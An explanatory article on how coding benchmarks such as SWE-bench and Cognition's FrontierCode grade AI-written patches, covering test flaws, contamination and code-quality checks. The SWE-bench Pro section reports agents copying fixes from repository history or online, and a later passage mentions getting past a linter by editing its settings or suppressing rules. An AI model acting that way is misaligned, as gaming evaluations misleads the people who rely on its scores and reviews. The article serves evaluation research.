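# How Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark grades whether AI-written code is fit to merge

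## Background: what coding benchmarks test and what code review asks

FrontierCode is a benchmark for AI coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and edit code on their own. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, released the first version in June 2026. Each task comes from a real open-source software project, and the grade is meant to reflect whether the people who run that project would accept the agent's change. Earlier coding benchmarks, above all SWE-bench and its descendants, test only whether the change passes a set of automated tests, but code that works can still be unacceptable to the project.

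### How a change gets into a project

A repository is a folder that holds a project's source code and a record of every change made to it. Programmers save changes in units called commits, and anyone can return the whole folder to its state at any commit. Most open-source projects keep their repositories on the website GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues.

Suppose a small library for online shops has a function, `parse_price`, that turns text into a number. A user opens an issue: the function crashes on "1,200" because of the comma. A volunteer writes a fix and sends it as a patch, also called a diff, which lists only the lines to delete and the lines to add:

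```diff
 def parse_price(text):
-    return int(text)
+    return int(text.replace(",", "", 1))
```

The patch removes the line marked with a minus sign and puts the line marked with a plus sign in its place. The volunteer submits the patch as a pull request (PR), a proposed change that other people can read and discuss before it becomes part of the project. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or reject changes, then decides whether to accept the pull request, which is called merging it.

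Many projects run automated checks on every pull request, usually before a person reviews it. A server builds the program from source, runs the project's tests, and runs a linter, which flags style violations and suspicious code. A test is a few lines of code that call part of the program and compare the result with the right answer, for instance that `parse_price("1,200")` gives 1200. If all the checks pass, the maintainer knows that the change breaks nothing the project already tests for.

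The rest of the review is a matter of judgement. A reviewer of the patch above might remember that the library already has a function for cleaning up numbers, which two other parts of the program use. Duplicating that logic means somebody will have to fix the next bug in two places. The reviewer would also want a new test for the comma case, so that nobody brings the bug back. If the volunteer had also reformatted forty unrelated lines, the reviewer would probably ask them to undo those changes, because someone has to read each one now and it may mislead someone later. None of these complaints is about what the program does today. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists similar expectations that users seldom write down: reuse what the codebase already provides, follow its conventions, and write tests that can catch a bug. A change is mergeable when it meets the project's standard on all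 of this and the maintainer would accept it as it stands.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned the history of such projects into an exam. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a GitHub issue, and that also changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests twice, before and after applying the human fix, and threw out every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. Grading one of them goes like this:

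1. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository at its base commit, the state just before the human fix. It sees neither that fix nor the tests.
2. The model writes a patch.
3. The grading program applies the patch to the repository. A patch that does not fit the files fails here.
4. The program runs the "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the unfixed code and pass once somebody has solved the issue.
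5. It also runs "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed before the fix and should go on passing. They catch regressions, meaning damage to things that used to work. The median task has 51 of them.
6. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

One task concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue was that a section called "Other Parameters" was badly formatted when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this kind of work, found the right function but rewrote it as though the setting were always on. The patch failed because one of the tests ran the code with the setting off and got the wrong output. Tests are good at quickly catching mistakes like this, which are easy to miss when reading the code.

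In that first experiment, the models had no tools and had to write each patch from files that a search program had picked out. Claude 2 performed best, resolving 1.96% of the tasks.

Jimenez and colleagues did not think tests were enough. They found that model-written code was often less thorough, less efficient or harder to read than the human version. In the eleven patches they examined closely, models wrote primitive Python that ignored the helper code around it, while the human authors had often improved the program's structure. Eleven patches by 2023 models are weak evidence about current agents. But the grading has a gap however good the models are, because none of the six steps would detect that a patch duplicates an existing function or includes forty unrelated lines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that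 pass the tests.

### The two kinds of grading error

Even if only working behaviour counts, a grader can make two kinds of error, which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls false positives and false negatives.

A false positive is a bad solution that the grader accepts. For example, the patch to `parse_price` above deletes only the first comma, so "1,200" now works but "1,200,000" still crashes. If the issue's only test uses "1,200", the task counts as resolved.

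A false negative is a good solution that the grader rejects. Suppose the issue also required a clear error message when the text is not a number, and an agent's version prints "not a valid price". If the test checks for the exact words "invalid price", which appear nowhere in the issue, the agent fails even though its code does everything the user wanted.

SWE-bench is open to both errors because the person who wrote the tests had usually just written the fix, and wanted to confirm that this particular fix worked. They had no reason to think about how someone else might solve the same problem differently, or how a half-finished solution might pass. Both errors are hard to reduce at once, because stricter tests let fewer bad patches through but also tend to fail more good patches that look different from the original fix.

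### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove flawed tasks from the original set. Expert engineers, three to a task, checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The grading procedure, the language (Python) and the twelve source projects stayed the same. The tasks are mostly small. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the engineers judged 39% of them to need less than fifteen minutes and another 52% to need less than an hour. They also report that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Verified nevertheless became the benchmark that AI companies quoted when they launched a model.

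On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting that number. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is false negatives, where the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one task, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A solution that calls the function anything else fails before any test runs. In another, from the mathematics library SymPy, the task description covers only one of the three bugs fixed in the original pull request, but the tests cover all three.

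The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model had trouble with them, so it would be far too high as an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. That is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other 362, and it is still well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier from a much smaller sample. The best models at the time had reached 80.9%. If those 82 tasks couldn't be solved fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be around 84%, leaving the benchmark almost no room to measure further improvement.

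The other reason is contamination. SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, which AI companies use to train their models, so the models had seen the answers. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

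The two faults make each other worse. A capable programmer cannot pass an unfair test from the issue alone, so a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage. Near the top of the scale, a higher score on Verified could simply mean that a model remembers more of the fixes. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

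### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had published the previous September. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public. These cover four languages (Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript), and their reference solutions average 107 lines over four files, compared with 33 lines over fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. To limit contamination, the public tasks come only from projects under copyleft licences, which should discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. Another 276 tasks come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups.

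Grading still relies on fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, but the prompt has changed. Each task adds a written list of requirements to the issue and, where the tests call new functions by name, an "interface" that gives those names. An agent given the Pylint task in this form would have known about `get_annotation` in advance. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score dropped from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false negatives, which surely explain part of it. But the list of requirements, which a user reporting a bug wouldn't supply, also tells the agent things it would otherwise have to work out. The experiment can't separate the effect of making the task fairer from the effect of making it easier.

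Pro did not remain the recommended benchmark for long either. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited those tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human judgement found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while a separate panel of engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that require details the prompt leaves out. This time the audit also counted tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the automated review's figure. Such tests are harder to notice than unfair ones, because there is no obvious reason to inspect a task that everybody passes.

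Agents had also found ways to copy fixes instead of writing them. In some set-ups, the repository's history included the fix the agent was supposed to write. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents agents getting the answer from the history or looking for it online, and describes how the center hid the history and blocked access to GitHub in its own runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding models that copied solutions this way.

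Deng and colleagues also included rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) and assessments of code quality among the work they left for the future.

### FrontierCode and its versions

FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written pull request. Lu and colleagues at Cognition built it with more than twenty open-source developers, who wrote tasks for projects they maintain. It uses tests to check that the code works. It also grades what a reviewer would look at, including whether the agent's own tests are good, whether the patch stays within its task, and whether the code suits the rest of the project. Cognition claims that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro. The company has a commercial interest in the benchmark, since it sells a coding agent, trains its own models, and uses FrontierCode scores to advertise them.

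Version 1.0 appeared on 8 June 2026 with 150 tasks. Version 1.1 was in use by 8 July, when *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), Cognition's announcement of a new model, reported scores on it. This revision separates legitimate use of the internet from looking up the solution, and a run flagged for looking up the solution scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page. Cognition opened a public leaderboard on 17 July. On 27 October, version 2.0 replaced the earlier tasks with harder ones from 55% more repositories, and the leaderboard now shows its results. Because the tasks and the standards changed, a FrontierCode score means little without its version number.

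## Where the tasks come from and what the agent is told

Many of the faults in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro come from how the tasks were collected. Programs assembled them from merged pull requests, with the merged code as the reference solution (a patch that counts as correct). This takes little work and yields thousands of tasks, but nobody wrote the issue, the code and the tests to fit together as an exam. After auditing SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI similarly noted that issues and pull requests often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the code and the tests do not always match. OpenAI hoped that experienced software developers would build future benchmarks specifically for testing models, and FrontierCode is such a benchmark.

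### Tasks written by hand

For version 1.0, maintainers wrote tasks for 36 repositories. The contributors Lu and colleagues name include maintainers of Celery, which runs background jobs for Python programs, and Mattermost, a workplace chat program. Each task took its author more than 40 hours and went through several rounds of revision with Cognition's researchers and other contributors. The 150 tasks therefore took more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

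Each task takes so much to produce that there can't be many. SWE-bench Pro has about 45 tasks per repository, and FrontierCode 1.0 has about four. A single project is therefore less likely to dominate the result the way Django does in SWE-bench Verified. But each task also counts for more, and in a set of 50, one task can move the average by two percentage points.

Maintainers picked the material for the tasks by hand, from chains of several pull requests and from freeform requests. In the `parse_price` example, suppose the project merged the patch that deletes only the first comma. A week later, a second pull request made "1,200,000" work, and a third moved the clean-up into the library's shared function. A program that turns single pull requests into tasks might pick the first one, and the benchmark would then treat half-finished code as the right answer. A maintainer who remembers all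 three can set one task that requires the final result. Freeform requests also let maintainers set useful work that has no issue or pull request behind it.

Lu and colleagues picked the tasks by hand and wanted challenging ones, so the set is not a random sample of the work these projects need. If an agent solved 30% of the tasks, maintainers would not necessarily accept 30% of its everyday pull requests. The projects are also unusual. They are popular and, unlike plenty of commercial code, they have maintainers who have reviewed thousands of changes and hold firm views on style.

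Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode 1.0 covers three times as many programming languages as SWE-bench Pro, which has four, so the total is about twelve. This range probably matters more for a benchmark of code quality than for one that only runs tests, since programmers in different languages disagree about what good code looks like.

### The two parts of the prompt

The agent starts with the repository at its base commit, inside a container, an isolated environment. Epoch AI describes each task in version 1.1 as one repository and one issue, which the agent works on without help. A task may be based on several pull requests, but the agent sees a single request.

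One part of the agent's prompt describes the task, and the other gives the project's standing rules for tests, linting and style. The rules are much like an AGENTS.md file, which many projects use to instruct coding agents.

Lu and colleagues publish one example in full. It concerns jsonschema, a project written in C++ that prints warnings from many places in its code. The task description is about fifty words long. It asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, in a particular file, and for the agent to use that function wherever the program prints a warning. Three conditions apply:

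- The warnings must go to standard error, the channel that programs use for messages about problems.
- They must appear whether or not the user has asked for detailed output.
- The function must add the prefix "warning:" by itself.

The guidelines are more than twice as long and would apply to almost any change to the project. They require the agent to run the formatter and to add or update tests unless existing ones clearly cover the change. New tests must use one of two formats, and the agent has to register them in a specific file or they won't run. The agent must also start from the commit provided.

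The short description gives the function's exact name, location and return type, so no agent should fail over a name it couldn't have guessed, as happened in the Pylint task. The agent has to work out for itself where the warnings are, which tests to write, and how to handle a warning that runs over several lines.

According to Lu and colleagues, the task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. That comparison appears to leave out the guidelines, which make up most of the prompt in the jsonschema example. SWE-bench Pro's prompts are long because they include added requirements that keep its tests from rejecting good solutions. With shorter descriptions, FrontierCode needs some other protection against unfair failures, so it relies on its authors' knowledge of the projects and on tests that can accept solutions built in different ways.

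### Why the prompt leaves things out

Cognition explains the choice by contrasting it with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. In that task, the agent must write a faster replacement for the part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that checks whether two networks have the same structure. The prompt gives the name under which other programs will import the new library and lists the features the agent can skip. It even specifies that the number 1 and the value `True` count as the same label, as in Python. It also describes the hidden grader, which requires the results to match those of NetworkX 3.4.2 and the new code to be at least 5,000 times faster on average on random pairs of 300-node networks.

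The passage Cognition quotes from this prompt sets the goal and the limits, leaving almost no doubt about what counts as success. Cognition claims that the prompt fully specifies the approach, but the quoted passage leaves the agent to work out how to make the code 5,000 times faster, which is presumably the hard part.

Users seldom write prompts like that. In Cognition's experience with Devin, models have trouble inferring what a user wants, respecting unstated constraints, and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change, so a person has to step in. A benchmark can't measure these abilities if its prompts spell everything out. If the prompt for `parse_price` told the agent to use the library's existing clean-up function, nearly every agent would do so, and the result would show only that agents can follow an instruction, not whether they would look for such a function before writing their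 own. Version 2.0 extends the idea from style to working behaviour, with "thoroughness" criteria for correctness requirements that the agent has to infer.

But a short prompt can also leave out requirements that nobody could guess. A maintainer may write a private preference into the rubric and fail every agent whose code doesn't follow it. To an outsider, this would look the same as a hard task.

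OpenAI faced the same problem in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. It counted a missing requirement as a fault only if the agent could not reasonably have inferred it, for example from nearby code or the project's conventions. AI investigators searched the repository, ran tests and studied how earlier attempts had failed, and five engineers also reviewed each flagged task. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the AI investigators' fault categories in only 74% of cases. Some of that disagreement concerned other kinds of fault, but it suggests that careful reviewers won't always agree on which omissions are fair.

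The jsonschema task is a good test of the objection, because Claude Opus 4.8 consistently fails it over something the prompt does not state outright. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, while Opus 4.8 sends only the first line through it and prints the rest directly. In simplified form:

```cpp
// What the maintainer wants
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
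              << "Second line\n";

// What Opus 4.8 writes
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`. Lu and colleagues object that the agent's version depends on `LOG_WARNING()` always writing there. If a programmer later changed the function to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

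The prompt is fair in this example because an agent could have inferred the maintainer's requirement. The task was to put all warnings behind one function, and the second line of a warning is part of the warning. It is less clear that the requirement should be a blocker, a criterion that sets the whole score to zero when a solution fails it. The program still works, and a reviewer could get the problem fixed with a one-line comment.

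One published example isn't enough to judge the other 149 tasks. Maintainers are well placed to know what their projects require, but they can easily overlook what a newcomer wouldn't know. So Cognition's researchers solved a random subset of the tasks themselves, partly to check that the instructions were clear.

Lu and colleagues also justify the short prompts on the grounds that the agent gets the same context as a human contributor. That is true at the start, but a human who is unsure can then ask a question under the issue, or submit a first attempt and revise it after the maintainer comments. The agent can do neither. The benchmark is therefore a fair model of a user who hands over a task and walks away, but a weaker one of open-source work, where people settle many unstated requirements by talking.

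### Stricter standards and the three task sets

Lu and colleagues chose to make the tasks harder by raising the standard for accepting patches, and kept the patches themselves fairly small. Their reference patches are smaller than those of DeepSWE, another benchmark for coding agents, yet they report that FrontierCode is harder for agents. In the jsonschema task, for example, finding and replacing every warning is routine work, but the strongest model of the time still failed.

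Agents have become good at producing large amounts of working code, so the size of a task may soon stop distinguishing them. Judging small tasks on quality could still do so, and it matches what maintainers worry about, since even a ten-line change can be unacceptable. But a low score is harder to interpret. It is obvious when an agent has failed to build a large feature, whereas failing a small task on a quality criterion is meaningful only if the criterion is a good one. Some of the extra difficulty also comes from the scoring, because a solution that passes every functional test can still get zero.

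Version 1.0 divides its tasks into three nested sets. Extended contains all 150, Main the hardest 100, and Diamond the hardest 50. The newsletter Latent Space (2026), which was involved in the project, reports that FrontierCode takes its name from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, which also inspired the focus of the hardest set.

Because the sets overlap, their scores understate how sharply difficulty rises. The launch results can be used to estimate a model's average on each group of 50 tasks. Extended has 150 tasks, Main has 100 and Diamond has 50, so the average on the easiest 50 is three times the Extended score minus twice the Main score. The average on the middle 50 is twice the Main score minus the Diamond score.

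| Model | Easiest 50 | Middle 50 | Hardest 50 (Diamond) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 87% | about 55% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 79% | about 28% | 3.8% |

These figures are approximate because Lu and colleagues report each model at its best reasoning effort (a setting for how much reasoning the model does), which could differ between sets, but the pattern is still clear. On the easiest third, Kimi K2.6, then the best open model on the benchmark, came within about eight points of the leader. In the middle third the gap was about 27 points. On Diamond both models scored so low that the gap could only be small.

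The launch post does not explain how Cognition ranked the tasks by difficulty. If the company used the models' own results, as is common, then low Diamond scores are partly a product of the selection, because the 50 tasks would be the ones those models failed most often. A newer model's improvement on those tasks would still be informative, but a score of 13.4% on Diamond would not measure how often the model writes acceptable code. Cognition reported version 1.1 results only for Main and Extended, according to Epoch AI.

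### Larger and more varied tasks in version 2.0

Version 2.0 keeps the basic method but uses 55% more repositories, which would be about 56 if the increase is measured from version 1.0's 36. Cognition reports that the tasks also cover more kinds of work, including security patches and performance improvements.

Both additions suit a benchmark that looks beyond ordinary tests. A program with a security hole usually behaves correctly for honest users, and a patch that closes only one route to the hole can look complete. In performance work, the program may already give the right answers, and the agent has to make it faster without breaking anything or leaving code that others can't follow.

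The tasks are also larger than in version 1.1. The average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger. Changed lines per file rose by only about 13%, so most of the additional work comes from changing more files. An agent therefore has to find more of the places that a change affects.

In FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition partly retreated from adding difficulty through standards alone by including larger tasks and new kinds of work. It also made the grading stricter, with 43% more blocking criteria. Any of these changes could cause a model to score lower on 2.0 than on 1.1, and the two totals don't show which did. The drop is therefore weak evidence about code quality in particular.

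### Why the reference solution often differs from the merged code

FrontierCode lets a task's author change the reference solution, whereas a scraped benchmark uses whatever the project merged. Cognition reports that the reference differs from the original project's pull request in 60% of the tasks in version 1.0 and 80% of those in 2.0.

The main reason is that merged code contains mistakes. When Cognition audited solutions taken from the original repositories, its human and automated reviewers often found subtle edge cases that those solutions handled wrongly. In one task, an AI agent running an audit discovered a security vulnerability in the project's own code. After a person confirmed the finding, Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Such details matter more in 2.0 because an attack often depends on one small oversight. Another reason is probably that some tasks combine several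 pull requests, so there is no single merged patch to copy.

An uncorrected error in the reference can cause correct code to fail or buggy code to pass. If the merged version of `parse_price` turned "-1,200" into 1200, an agent that kept the minus sign would fail a test based on that output. If the author never noticed the bug and wrote no test for negative prices, an agent with the same bug would pass.

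Correcting the reference may also reduce the advantage of models that remember the merged fix from training, since that fix could still contain the original mistake and fail. This works only if the rubric has a criterion for what the author corrected, and even then, remembering the fix would give the agent a head start. In version 1.0, the reference is the same as the merged code in about 60 of the 150 tasks, so those tasks don't have this protection.

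The corrections mean that a task can reject code that maintainers actually merged. If a task's author finds a bug in the original pull request and makes fixing it a blocker, an agent that submitted the merged code line for line would score zero. Most maintainers would presumably welcome the stricter check, since they would not have merged the bug had they seen it. But the agent then has to meet the standard of a reviewer who has spent 40 hours on one change, and few pull requests are reviewed that closely.

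## Checks that run the code and the agent's own tests

A task's author has to turn this standard into checks that a computer can apply to any patch. FrontierCode gives authors six kinds of check, four of which run code: hidden tests, hidden tests that a language model first adapts to the agent's solution, the agent's own tests, and a shell command. Lu and colleagues prefer ordinary tests for anything a program can decide by a fixed rule, such as whether the code gives the right answers.

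### Classical tests

Cognition calls ordinary hidden tests "classical". The grader copies test files the agent has never seen into the repository as the agent left it, runs them, and removes them. The patch passes if all the tests pass. Removing the files presumably stops them from interfering with other checks, such as the one that counts how many files the agent changed.

SWE-bench does almost the same thing. What differs is that FrontierCode's authors write their tests to judge other people's solutions, so they can aim at likely mistakes. For `parse_price`, an author might inject these three:

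```python
def test_one_comma():
    assert parse_price("1,200") == 1200

def test_two_commas():
    assert parse_price("1,200,000") == 1200000

def test_negative():
    assert parse_price("-1,200") == -1200
```

An `assert` makes a test fail if the statement after it is false. A patch that deletes only the first comma passes the first and last of these tests but crashes on "1,200,000", so it fails the check.

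A classical test can still accept bad code if its author overlooked a kind of input. Many Europeans write one and a half as "1,50", and none of the three tests would catch a patch that reads this as 150. Classical tests can also reject good code, usually because they depend on a name or wording that the agent had no reason to choose.

Some tests are also unreliable in themselves. In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) reused the SWE-bench tasks to study how well language models write tests. They first had to drop 311 of the 2,294 tasks because the project's own fix produced errors or did not reliably pass the project's tests. Some Django tests, for example, made web requests that occasionally returned a server error, and some slow SymPy tests ran out of time. An author who writes the tests and the reference solution together is much more likely to miss a test that fails one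 time in fifty than one that always fails.

### Command checks

A command check runs a shell command, the kind a programmer types into a terminal, on the agent's version of the repository. When the command finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. The patch passes if that number is 0, which by convention means success. Authors use these checks to find out whether the program still builds, whether the linter accepts the code, and whether the change has broken anything that used to work.

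In the jsonschema task, the guidelines tell the agent to run `make configure compile`, which builds the program, formats the code and applies many linter-like checks. They also tell it to make sure that running `make` leaves no further changes, because a change would mean that the agent had not formatted its code properly. If the grader has already committed the agent's patch, a command check for this rule could be a single line:

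```sh
make configure compile && git diff --exit-code
```

The part after `&&` runs only if the build succeeds, and it returns 1 if the formatter has altered any file.

A check that relies on an exit code can pass even when the code has problems. For example, a check's author might write `run_tests | tee log.txt` to save the test output in a file. The shell normally reports the exit code of the last program in the line, which is `tee`, not the test runner, so the check passes even if every test fails. An agent can also get past a linter by changing its settings or adding a comment that switches off a rule, and a reviewer might well object to either.

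Regression commands can reject good patches too, because some changes are supposed to break old tests. If the project had a test confirming that `parse_price("1,200")` raises an error, every correct solution would fail it. In the SWT-Bench data, human fixes broke an average of 1.5 existing tests each, and one broke 607. A FrontierCode author therefore has to decide which old tests should still pass.

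### Reverse-classical tests

The reverse-classical check runs the agent's submitted tests on the base commit, which still has the bug. The patch passes the check if the tests fail. A maintainer who asks for a new test wants it to fail if the bug ever comes back, and this is one way to check whether it would.

Suppose an agent fixes the comma bug and submits two tests:

```python
def test_comma():
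    assert parse_price("1,200") == 1200

def test_returns_number():
    assert isinstance(parse_price("1200"), int)
```

On the base commit, `test_comma` fails because the old function crashes on the comma. The other test passes because it only checks that "1200" produces a whole number, which the old function already did. It would still pass if somebody removed the fix, so it doesn't protect against this bug.

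Agents run a lot of checks like the second one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit in 643 attempts at 110 bug-fixing tasks, then repeated each check on the original buggy code. Of the 2,548 passing checks that allowed a fair comparison, 46.0% also passed on the buggy code. In 23.8% of attempts without extra prompting, the agent submitted a patch even though none of its passing checks distinguished the fixed code from the buggy code. These figures include throwaway scripts and existing tests that the agent chose to run, so the share could be quite different among the tests that agents submit for review. But they suggest that a grader shouldn't assume a passing test is useful.

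Writing a good test and writing a good fix also seem to be separate abilities. Mündler and colleagues had the same agent, SWE-agent, attempt both on 276 issues. It fixed 50 and wrote a successful test for 44, but it did both on only seven issues, and about eight would be expected by chance. In another part of their experiment, Xu and Wu told the agent after each passing check whether the check also passed on the buggy code. The share of attempts without a useful check fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent received only a general reminder, but the share of bugs fixed was nearly the same (66.8% against 66.0%). FrontierCode's separate check on the agent's tests therefore probably measures something that its hidden tests miss.

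Cognition's condition for passing is that "the tests fail" on the old code, but Cognition doesn't specify whether one failure is enough or every test must fail. Requiring every test to fail would penalise an agent for including tests that pass on the old code. Good pull requests often include such tests to protect existing behaviour that the change might have broken. In SWT-Bench, only about two-thirds of the tests that human developers added with their fixes went from failing to passing.

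The check also suits some tasks better than others. If the task is to make a function faster, the old code already gives the right answers, so a sensible correctness test will pass before and after the change. Authors presumably leave the check out of such tasks or apply it only to speed tests.

### Tests that fail for the wrong reason

A test can fail on old code for reasons unrelated to whether it checks anything. Suppose the task is to add a function, `format_price`, that turns the number 1200 into the text "1,200". The agent submits this test:

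```python
def test_format_price():
    format_price(1200)
```

The test has no `assert`, so it passes whatever the function returns, as long as the function doesn't crash. The function doesn't exist on the base commit, so Python stops with an error and the test fails, and the reverse-classical check counts that as success. Similarly, in the jsonschema task, a C++ test that calls `LOG_WARNING()` can't compile on the base commit.

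Lu and colleagues see a test's failure on the old code as a sign that the agent understood the problem well enough to write an effective test. That is reasonable when the task is to fix an existing function, but a test for a new function may fail only because it mentions a function the old code doesn't have. For this reason, Xu and Wu set aside tests that import a function found only in the agent's patch. Together with checks they could not rerun for other reasons, such as missing files and timeouts, these made up 9.9% of everything they recorded.

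In SWT-Bench, Mündler and colleagues also ran the tests on the fixed code. A set of tests succeeds only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes once the human fix is in place, and no test fails on the fixed code. LIBRO, a method in which a model writes several tests and a program picks the most promising, produced a test that failed on the old code for 60.1% of issues. It produced one that also passed on the fixed code for only 15.2% of issues. If failing on the old code had been enough, about three-quarters of LIBRO's apparent successes would have been false positives.

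That result comes from GPT-4, which had to write tests from the issue and the old code alone. An agent working on a FrontierCode task writes its tests alongside a patch and can run them on it, which should leave far fewer of them broken. But Cognition does not state that the agent's tests must pass on its own patch. The only condition in the launch post is that they fail on the base commit, and Cognition's post on version 2.0 refers readers back to the launch post for the grading methods. A task author could check that the tests pass by adding a command check that runs the project's whole test suite, including the agent's additions, on the patched code. It is unclear whether every task has such a check.

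The comparison also depends on which fixed code the grader uses. Here are the results for five tests that an agent might submit with a correct fix for the comma bug:

| Agent's test | Old code | Agent's patch | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,200" gives 1200 | fails | passes | passes |
| "1200" gives 1200 | passes | passes | passes |
| "1,200" gives 12 (a typing error) | fails | fails | fails |
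| `strip_commas`, a helper the agent added, works | fails | passes | fails |
| Calls `parse_price("1,200")` but checks nothing | fails | passes | passes |

The reverse-classical check on its own rejects only the test of "1200". If the tests must also pass on the agent's patch, the grader catches the typing error as well. Requiring them to pass on the reference solution would exclude the test of `strip_commas`, which may be good but calls a function the reference doesn't have. A test can also depend on the agent's solution without calling a new function. Xu and Wu set aside tests that import such functions, yet of the remaining checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's patch, 26.9% failed on the developer's fix. The agent's own patch is therefore the fairer comparison for a pull request, but an agent that misunderstands the task can write the same mistake into both the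 code and the test.

The test that checks nothing gets through under every version of the rule. Catching it takes a different method.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a program makes small deliberate changes to working code and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If the test results change, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If the results stay the same, the mutant "survives" and reveals a weakness in the tests. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants killed.

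A correct fix for the comma bug is `int(text.replace(",", ""))`, which deletes every comma. Three possible mutants are:

```python
int(text.replace(".", ""))      # deletes full stops instead
-int(text.replace(",", ""))     # returns the negative
int(text.replace(",", "", 1))   # deletes only the first comma
```

The test that checks nothing kills only the first mutant, which crashes on "1,200". The test that requires 1200 kills the second as well. Both miss the third, the half-finished patch from the start of the example, but an agent could kill it by adding a test with "1,200,000". Line coverage, a common measure of how much of the code the tests run, would be 100% for both tests. *MIST-RL* (2026) also criticizes coverage for counting the lines the tests reach without showing whether they check the result.

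*Who Verifies the Builder* (2026), a paper on independent checks for agent-written software, reports that test suites that kill more mutants tend to find more real faults. It also describes ACH, a system at Meta that creates mutants to represent particular kinds of fault and then generates tests to kill them.

The method has two well-known drawbacks. The first is computing time, since the tests must run again for each mutant. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives the example of Google's two billion lines of code, for which computing a mutation score is generally infeasible. This seems a weak objection for FrontierCode, which would need to mutate only the lines in one patch. The second drawback is more serious. The same paper reports an estimate that 5 to 20% of mutants are equivalent, meaning that the code looks different but behaves identically. In Python, `text.replace(",",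 "", -1)` still deletes every comma, so no test could detect that mutant. A person would have to remove equivalent mutants, and a task's author can't do it in advance because each agent's patch is different.

Cognition does not list mutation testing among FrontierCode's methods. Its tool "mutagent", despite the name, does something else.

### Adaptive classical grading

Mutagent is FrontierCode's method for grading good solutions that would fail fixed tests over names or wording. SWE-bench Pro tells every agent which names to use, whereas FrontierCode makes adjustments after the agent has written its solution. The grader gives a language model the author's tests and the agent's solution, and the model edits either the tests and their surroundings or the application code so that the tests and code work together. The patch passes if the tests then pass. Lu and colleagues recommend the method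 for complex tasks that have many valid solutions.

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that formats prices but does not name it. The author's solution calls it `format_price`, and the hidden test reads:

```python
from shop import format_price

def test_thousands():
    assert format_price(1200) == "1,200"
```

The agent has called its function `price_to_text`. Without help, the test would stop at the first line, as happened with `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. A good edit changes only that line:

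```diff
-from shop import format_price
+from shop import price_to_text as format_price
```

The test can now find the agent's function and still requires the same answer. The model could instead add `format_price = price_to_text` to the application code. Either edit removes a false negative without making the test easier to pass. OpenAI found many false negatives of this kind in SWE-bench Pro, so the potential benefit is large.

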